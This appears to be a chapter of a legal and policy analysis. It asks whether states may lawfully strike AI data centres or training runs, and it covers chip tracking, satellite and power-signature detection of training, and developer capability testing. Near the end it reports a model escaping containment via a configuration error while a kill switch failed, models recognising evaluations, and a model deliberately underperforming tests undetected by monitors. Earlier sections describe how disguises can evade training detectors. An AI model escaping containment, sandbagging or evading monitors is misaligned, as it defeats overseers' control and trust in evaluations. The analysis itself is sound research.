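A state that wanted to stop a dangerous AI project as early as possible would act while the developer was still gathering compute. It would probably have little trouble finding the data centre. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers on it in July 2025. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are misleading because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret. The state would have more difficulty showing what the computers were for.

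### What outsiders can see

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, so outsiders can estimate how many chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. The paper suggests that further work could account for much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced.

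Smuggling makes that remainder more worrying. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which gives some buyers a reason to use front companies. Sales records show who first bought a chip but not where it is now. If one owner had all the untraced chips, it could build a hidden cluster of roughly the same order of size as the largest known one. But the chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners, and a cluster that size would still need buildings and about a gigawatt of electricity.

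Buildings and power supplies are harder to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American developers normally need a permit for them, and the application may include the number of generators, their power and the site plans. Satellite images sometimes show equipment that official records do not. xAI installed gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, for its Memphis data centres. The state regulator had confirmed 46 turbines there when Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, counted 59 in images from May 2026.

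Outsiders can often also tell when a data centre starts running. Moving fan blades leave coloured smears in some satellite images, and cooling towers give off visible vapour in cold weather. A data centre in use stays at a fairly steady temperature day and night. DataCentreNews UK reports that the British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to twenty times a day.

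Epoch measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The largest site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the successor to xAI. Epoch's pages on *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger* give the dates when builders began clearing the land and when the first computers came on.

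| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Land clearing | First operation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |

Colossus 2 had a head start from using an existing building, and took about 16 months to reach 946 megawatts. New Carlisle took 32 months to pass a gigawatt. The next three sites, in Abilene, Ohio and Atlanta, have between 636 and 824 megawatts each.

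These figures are fairly good estimates. Epoch counts the cooling units, works out how much heat they can remove, and infers the power and the chips from that. It expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. New Carlisle, the second-largest site in the world by power, has no external cooling equipment, so Epoch relied on permits, finished roofs and reports about the chips.

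The dates are less exact, because Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Epoch also estimates that its tracker covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should do better, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

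### One building, many uses

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expressed doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Epoch's work suggests they often can, because AI chips give off so much heat in so little space. At Horinger, Epoch found cooling on the scale that AI needs in only two of the three zones. But nobody can tell from the cooling equipment whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model, let alone what that model will be able to do. Developers can do both in the same building and switch chips between the two without construction work.

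Outsiders may not know whose project a data centre serves. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but in May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to rent all of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2 has three users. For a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. Much of this secrecy is commercial, so a hidden tenant is weak evidence of a dangerous project.

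Groundbreaking is therefore an early sign of *capacity*, but a state can watch the entire construction of a data centre without reaching S, the date of a reliable sign of danger.

### How well do chips predict progress?

Arnold argues that even a full count of chips, compute and data centres would not reliably show how close a developer was to superintelligence. New algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data may matter just as much, and none of them is visible in satellite images. A state that counts only hardware could miss a real advance, or could see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that the buyer was trying to build superintelligence.

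Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company had spent much less than its American rivals and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Financial markets fell sharply. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, said they were surprised.

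The example supports only part of the argument, though. OpenAI had shown a similar model, o1, four months earlier, so DeepSeek was catching up and already knew that such a model was possible. R1 is good evidence that a follower can succeed with fewer chips than a leader, but much weaker evidence that a developer could be *first* to superintelligence without a great many chips. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which is hard to explain if developers thought they could do without the extra computation.

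Newer figures on the gap between China and the United States support the same point. The site at Ulanqab has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth as many as Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, so a site that size is about two years behind the largest. Yet the best Chinese models trail the strongest American ones by only some months, although Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States in January 2026, as eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported. The gap in models is smaller than the gap in sites partly because a Chinese developer can combine several sites, rent chips abroad and learn from published research. An analyst who judged China's progress by its largest visible site would have badly underestimated it.

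Experts also disagree about how much compute is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, and two of the others allow a thousand times more, 10²⁷. Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is five hundred times the lowest limit and half the highest. If Colossus 2 ran at a third of its peak speed, it would pass the lowest limit in about 17 minutes and the highest in about 12 days. The limits differ partly because of different attitudes to risk, and a cautious treaty can reasonably set a low one. But a government trying to show that a particular data centre threatens it with attack needs better evidence than a limit on which experts differ by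 a factor of a thousand.

### How the sign can fade

All of this assumes that the project is large and in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of about 1 megawatt has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. That is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better tools.

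A developer might instead spread its training over several such sites. Epoch says that xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so eleven sites just below the satellite limit would match the whole cluster, if the developer could make them work together. That is far from certain, since the chips have to exchange data constantly and any link between sites can fail. In late 2025 Epoch guessed that companies would mostly keep each training run in one place for the next two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. But Epoch was thinking of companies that could build in the open, and a government that feared an airstrike would have a much stronger reason to accept the difficulties of splitting up a run.

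It might also try to hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One suggestion is to put them under the sea, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training. Whistleblowers are another possible source of evidence besides satellites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes could still work when a developer splits its project among small clusters.

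Renting capacity abroad also hides a project, because outsiders can see the data centre but not who is using it. Epoch lists a 240-megawatt site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, but names no user for it in its power data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are. A state that traced a dangerous project to rented chips would also face a legal problem, because bombing them would mean attacking a country that might have known nothing about the project.

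The last change may matter most over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous project could eventually fit into a facility too ordinary to attract attention. Better chips also reduce the size of the facility needed. In 2026, the leading developers still need big data centres, which are easy to see.

### Applying the three tests

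A purchase of chips or a half-built data centre fails the strict temporal test, since nobody is about to attack with it. Construction may take another year, followed by a training run.

A large chip purchase or a new data centre also fails the last-window test. The developer has no dangerous model and so no capability to attack. Schmitt's looser reading of June 2025 would not change this, because a government looking at a building site can't tell which abilities a future model will have or when it will have them. The government can't infer a decision to attack either, because nearly everyone who builds a data centre means to sell computing or AI services. Even a public threat might not be enough. A government that threatened its rivals with a superintelligence it had not begun to train would resemble the adversary in Hayward's first example, who had announced an attack on the power grid but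 written no code.

One can adapt Begin's argument about Osirak to say that the last good opportunity to strike a data centre comes before training starts, since copies of a trained model could survive a later strike.

But this is an argument for striking just before the training run rather than when construction begins. Epoch puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. If a state bombed the building before the servers arrived, the owner could send them to another site, having lost some months and less than a third of the investment. A strike would be most effective later, once the chips are installed, and a state that attacked before then could hardly claim that it was acting at its last chance.

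Force at this stage would be preventive. Under the factor-based test, only the scale of the feared harm clearly favours it. There is no pattern of armed activity, the harm is distant, and later opportunities to act are likely. The chance that any one site will cause a catastrophe is unknown but presumably small, given how many sites there are. If scale could outweigh all of this, it would justify force against most of the sites on Epoch's list, and the United States would have the most to fear from the rule. An argument that allowed the United States to bomb the Horinger site would give China a stronger case for bombing Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about eighteen times the compute. A building permit also falls short of the clear evidence of a planned attack that Wright required.

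### Corn and Jensen on China's AI development

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American lawyers, reached a similar conclusion about a whole national programme. (Gary Corn is not the Geoff Corn whose work lay behind the American case on Iran.) In *"Attacking" Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) treat Chinese AI as a serious threat to American security and ask how the United States might lawfully obstruct it. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, *Attacking Big Data*, they nevertheless find China's AI development "extremely unlikely to meet the threshold of an imminent armed attack", and this rules out force in self-defence.

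They first consider China's research and development, which is normally neither an imminent armed attack nor a use of force. In most cases it also does not break the weaker rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. A country does not coerce others by improving its own technology. A breach of this rule might have allowed the United States to respond with *countermeasures*, acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may take in answer to another's wrong.

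Corn and Jensen think the United States could still secretly corrupt the data on which Chinese developers train their models, and that this would usually fall below the threshold of force. They read international law as having no general rule against sabotage by computer, so such an operation could be lawful if it was not coercive. Its legality would depend largely on where the data came from and how valuable they were to China. An operation that physically wrecked equipment, as Stuxnet did, would be legally riskier. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force, though no state has formally said so.

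They wrote before the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and their subject was competition between two powers rather than a machine that might escape control. A reader who expects superintelligence within a few years could fairly say that they underestimated the danger. But even if the finished project would be more dangerous than they thought, the capability and the decision are still missing when a state is only buying chips or building a data centre. Their alternative also weakens any claim of necessity, because a state that can still slow a project by quieter means will struggle to show that bombing is the only reasonable option left.

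### Is this the only stage with enough time?

The best objection is that later stages may be quick and invisible, so a state that waits for better evidence may get it too late to act. At this stage, it has months. A government that needed half a year to respond could have started when land clearing began at Colossus 2 and finished before the first cluster began operating. On this argument, if this is the last stage that outsiders can reliably see, it is also their last real chance to act, whether or not the law counts the threat as imminent.

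However, having plenty of time also makes force unnecessary. A state with a year to act can restrict chip exports, ask for an explanation, go to the Security Council or, as some writers propose, try to agree on red lines before anyone crosses them. Most of these measures may fail, and some would certainly fail against a determined rival. But the law still requires force to be necessary, and a government can hardly show that peaceful measures are hopeless when it doesn't know what the building is for. The argument that this is the last *visible* chance to act would also apply to every large data centre, including the harmless ones, since it is harder to tell what any of them is doing once the doors close.

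A government may also have less time than the months it takes to build a data centre, because a dangerous project may not need a new one. The sites on Epoch's list already have 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity between them. Anthropic got the whole of Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, by signing a contract, and a government watching only for construction would have had no warning.

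## Does the start of a training run change the legal position?

The start of a training run looks like a natural dividing line if the best time to bomb a data centre is just before training, while there are no new weights to copy. Some might also see it as the moment when the developer commits itself, which is a criterion in the last-window test.

### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Training has two main parts. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text and other data. This produces a *base model*, which contains a lot of knowledge but is poor at following instructions or finishing long tasks. In the second part, developers train it further. Much of this later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic check scores the attempt. The training software then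 adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Developers used to spend little compute on the second part. By January 2026, the leading laboratories had become "laser focused" on scaling it up, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In an extreme case, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true of the leading laboratories generally, but a disclosure about one coding model is weak evidence for that.

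During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. This is *inference*, the same process it uses to serve customers. Epoch AI describes reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" and assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during it, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. Reinforcement learning is also the part of training in which a model may run programs and use tools, so it could do some harm before the run is over.

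### How long a run takes and what it costs

The training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Algorithms improve roughly threefold each year and chips give more performance for their price, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who has spent a long time training with older methods. Epoch's central estimates imply that a leading run at the end of 2026 lasts about seven months, but Epoch thinks runs could reach the nine-month limit at any time between August 2025 and September 2029.

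Training runs vary much more in computation than in length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 took about a hundred times as many.

Few developers say what a single run costs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but these figures cover all of its computing. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro for about $0.5 million, and that a second run, for about $4 million, beat every open base model on its tests. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's methods would have needed more than $100 million to do as well.

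Magic measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous. The best closed models may also be well ahead. Still, a government that watched only for long and expensive runs would have missed this one. A site the size of Colossus 2 could in principle do the computation for Magic's larger run in under an hour.

### Can outsiders tell that training has begun?

In each step of a training run, the chips work at high power on a batch of data, then draw less power while they exchange results. In a large run this happens about once a second, and because thousands of chips do it together, the whole building's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to track this rhythm as it drifts. The method needs a power meter that takes at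 least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Satellites that pass overhead twenty times a day can detect that a data centre is hot, but not changes this fast.

Other researchers have tried to detect training from measurements taken closer to the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe round the power cable of a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether the current matched the work that the operator had declared.

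| Study | Without disguise | With disguise | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% caught when the evader had studied the detector and the disguise was new to it | Tamper-resistant chips, or a cloud provider that controls the machines |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 98–100% caught in the final version | A probe on the chip's power cable |
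| Kimpson | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of short recordings caught | A probe, and honest recordings of permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | 87% of the best-hidden runs caught within a day | A power meter at the site |

These are good results for inspectors. Disguising training also takes more time or compute. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The best disguise against the site meter varied the amount of work in each step. It did not slow the chips down, but in a small experiment the model needed 93 per cent more compute to learn as much. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to detect than training on one, partly because the traffic between the chips has a recognisable pattern.

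A foreign government would find these methods much harder to use without permission. Gargiulo and Kulp write that their signal does not depend on the operator's cooperation. That is true of the measurement, but someone still has to get the probe into the building and probably keep watch over it. A cloud provider could monitor a customer who rented its chips and might pass on what it found, but a developer with its own data centre has no such provider. A spy might be able to put a meter on the incoming power line. This is the most promising method for an outsider, but also the only one that was tested on simulated data. A battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm, and some sites may install one anyway to protect the grid.

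The error rate is also too high for a decision about force. If Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, one chip would raise about a thousand false alarms a year, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate and the true figure could be much higher or lower. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of readings, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. But their meter responds to anything with a similar rhythm, including some ordinary ways of serving customers in bulk.

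The methods also reveal little about a run's size, and even a small adjustment to a customer-service model counts as training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this by calculating the most computation that a given power record could conceal. Kimpson and colleagues consider limits based on total energy weak when the operator is trying to cheat.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than the kinds of training these studies focus on, because so much of it is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for regulators to rely on the difference.

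So far, outsiders have learned most from the developers themselves. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had moved pre-training from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. A commenter under that post noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities work to safety. A rival's spies might have noticed the transfers, but without the announcement they could easily have taken them for an ordinary reorganisation. Staff can also leak such plans, and a secret government project would presumably come to light only through leaks.

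### When does a run start?

Even a well-placed spy might struggle to say when a dangerous training run began. Pre-training has a start date, but a developer can keep training an existing base model for as long as this is useful. Composer 1.5, for example, used the same base model as its predecessor, with twenty times as much reinforcement learning. If extra training like this produced a dangerous ability, the relevant run would have begun long after pre-training ended.

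A model's release date doesn't help in working out when its training began. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, published in November by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, covers the last of them. If a leading run takes months, these can't have been four full runs one after another. The models must have shared earlier training, overlapped or taken much less time than Epoch's trend suggests. Google had also promised a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that it still hadn't been released.

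A training run doesn't always happen in one place, either. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run.

Every leading developer already has capable models from which to start the next one, which weakens the military case for striking at the start of a training run. A strike can no longer come before there are any weights to copy. Bombing the data centre would destroy chips and delay the developer, but the old weights would survive wherever the developer kept another copy, as would any part of the run at other sites.

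### Is starting a run a decision to attack?

Training that will take months does not meet the strict temporal test. The last-window test is harder to apply, because Schmitt's earlier version required the aggressor to have "irrevocably committed itself to attack", and starting a run is arguably such a commitment.

Suppose a developer has announced that it is building superintelligence and has just started a training run on its best chips. It can't use those chips for anything else during the run, and its managers will not want to fall behind competitors. A dangerous ability could emerge during training without anyone deciding to add it, and if the model then escaped, catastrophe might follow without any further human decision. On this view, starting the run sets the danger in motion, and a government that waited for someone to order an attack could wait until it was too late, because nobody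 would ever give that order.

The events of September 2026 lend this some support. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to release the model, and for a while the usual means of stopping it did not work.

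But people then stopped the training. OpenAI paused work on its latest models on about 26 September and announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it was resuming with stronger containment. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second pause in three months. OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. Condon dates the first pause to July, but ABC News' report on it, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), appeared on 18 August, so the public may have heard about it some weeks late. Anthropic postponed its own run although no incident had forced it to.

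A developer that stops a training run keeps most of what it has invested. It still has the latest checkpoint and can use the chips to serve customers until training resumes. It does lose time, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A government project in a tight race might refuse to accept that delay. President Trump said after OpenAI's September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But a state that claims its rival's commitment is irrevocable has to show more than the rival's determination to continue, because a project that is unwilling to stop may still be able to.

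Even if it could show that, the commitment would be to finish a model, and Schmitt's test requires a commitment to *attack*. Iraq could have been fully committed to completing the Osirak reactor without having decided to bomb anyone. The comparison with a fuse also depends on people knowing that there is a bomb at the other end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limits cautiously because "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. At the start of a run, the developer doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do, so the capability element is missing as well as the decision to attack.

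The start of a run could matter more if the government behind it already looked hostile. If that government had threatened its neighbour, attacked it with an earlier model and then begun training a better one for the same purpose, the run would be further evidence of its intent. But the neighbour's argument for self-defence would depend mostly on the threats and the earlier attack, and the existing model would be the more urgent danger.

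The factor-based test leads to much the same answer. Starting a run makes the feared harm somewhat more likely and removes one opportunity to prevent it. But there may be months left in which to prevent it, and the developer could stop voluntarily. Leading developers also start runs all the time, so the objection to a rule permitting force against most large data centres applies here too.

### A developer who means no harm

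Many people who worry about superintelligence expect an accident rather than an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which "inadvertently loses control of its AI" endangers every other state. Schmitt's test requires that the adversary has decided to attack, and when a state loses control by accident, it is hard to say who has made that decision.

The developer has decided to train a model, perhaps fully aware of the risk. The draft treaty cites Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Someone who believes that and carries on is risking other people's lives, and many would call that reckless, but it is not a decision to attack them. If the developer's government has failed to regulate the project, that is even further from a decision to attack.

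The remaining possible attacker is the AI itself. The draft treaty distinguishes between an AI that wipes out humanity on purpose, for instance to prevent people from building competitors, and one that does so as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Only the first involves anything like a decision to attack. No AI could make that decision until training had produced one capable of it, so a state that wants to act on the first day of the run could not point to such a decision. An AI would also be an unusual adversary in law, since it is neither a state nor, in any obvious sense, a group, and lawyers already disagree about whether armed groups can commit armed attacks.

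One way round this is to ask how certain the harm is, regardless of who intends it. The International Court of Justice took that approach in the Danube dam case. Even if its reasoning applied to self-defence, estimates of the risk from AI fall far short of the certainty it required. The draft treaty reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. That figure covers all future AI, so the chance that any particular training run will cause extinction must be lower, probably much lower.

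The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. If that is right, the harm would be close to certain once superintelligence existed. But a government would still need evidence that a particular training run would produce superintelligence, and nobody has that evidence on the first day of the run.

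The factor-based test could accommodate loss of control more easily, because a government could treat it as another way that grave harm might occur. Hayward already treats an adversary's decision to attack as a matter of probability. But Wright's version requires clear evidence that someone is planning and directing an attack, and a rule without this requirement would be hard to confine to AI. It would seem to permit an air strike on a neighbour's badly run nuclear power station, or on a laboratory careless with viruses.

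Force is also harder to justify as necessary when the developer has no hostile intent. A developer that might lose control of its model has as much reason as anyone to prevent that, so a warning backed by good evidence has some chance of working. Condon reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which gives the two governments at least one way to pass on such a warning. If the developer received the warning and kept training, it would be much easier to argue that persuasion had failed, though the developer would still not have decided to attack anyone.

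## If a dangerous capability appears during training, who finds out and when?

Some months into a training run, the developer may know what the model can do, because its staff test it during training. At the earlier stages, a threatened state has no evidence that the dangerous ability exists. A bad enough test result would be such evidence, but the developer holds it and may not be sure what it means.

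### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Developers can test any checkpoint they have saved. Asking it for dangerous help isn't enough, because a model that has learned to refuse would look harmless. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of the model by using a version that almost never refuses and giving it the best available *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

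OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest a problem. If the results are worrying or unclear, it can add slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and recommends whether to treat the model as having crossed a capability threshold. This recommendation is a judgement, so two careful groups could disagree about the same results.

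For biological weapons, testers check how useful the model's answers would be to someone trying to make one, and whether the model can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. For hacking, they give it software with known flaws and see whether it can break in. For AI research, they set it engineering tasks like those researchers do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes evidence of whether AI has sped up the company's own research. The company doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

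### What the current frameworks require

The third framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary, and the company has revised it eight times since September 2023. All three frameworks define thresholds and set out what the developer will do when a model reaches one.

| Framework | When the developer tests or reports | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months. An extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Safeguards and security that vary with the threshold. An outside review if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information |
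| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Before each major deployment, including important agents that only staff will use. At a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk | At "High", safeguards before deployment. At "Critical", safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | A full assessment before the first outside release of a new leading model. Lighter checks on checkpoints when later training ends | Tighter security, and safeguards before outside release. For AI-research ability, safeguards before high-risk internal use as well |

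None of the three companies promises a full round of tests at fixed intervals during a training run. Anthropic used to come closer: from October 2024 it aimed to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, or after six months of improvements made since training. The six-month interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams test often rather than well. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as Epoch AI estimates, a fourfold increase in effective compute also takes about six months. Anthropic's current deadlines are for publishing reports.

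A model could therefore cross a threshold weeks before anyone checks. Google DeepMind tries to get earlier warning by setting *alert thresholds* below the critical level. This works only if the model improves by less than the margin between the two levels from one assessment to the next. Anthropic once specified a sixfold margin in effective compute but dropped it in 2024, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

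Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop the work. If a Google model becomes able to give serious help with a cyber attack, Google DeepMind can keep training it and using it internally as long as its security is adequate. OpenAI has the strictest written rule, which it had to apply in August 2026.

### The Astra tests

Over a few days that month, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

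OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules and monitored the rest. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour in training. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff can thus learn of misbehaviour within the hour, but they won't learn of an ability the model has not yet used until a test reveals it.

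The testing took longer. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model with additional safeguards two days later.

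So it took people who had the weights, the training records and expert help 26 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. Even then, they had established that Astra had the ability by the time they tested it, but not when it had acquired it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. Some of the scrutiny would then happen before a dangerous capability appears, but this was a proposal, and OpenAI described its own guidelines as early ones.

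### Why the developer may not know

Some thresholds can be confirmed only after a model has crossed them. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical ability in AI research requires a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so nobody could confirm it until the faster pace had already lasted for months. The other definition, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning. Anthropic rewrote its equivalent threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

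A model's measured ability also depends on the tools its testers give it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33 per cent with a simple scaffold, the software that surrounds a model, and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold, though its weights were the same. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability in March could pass it in September because someone has written better software around it or let it use more computation on each problem. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a "lower bound" on what the model can do.

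The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers scored higher than that developer's older models.

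These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test in ordinary work, because the researchers asked it outright. The researchers also didn't measure whether models behave differently once they notice. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator declining to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors detecting it. Hiding an ability when instructed to is different from choosing to hide it, but a low score on a capability test is now weaker evidence that a model is safe.

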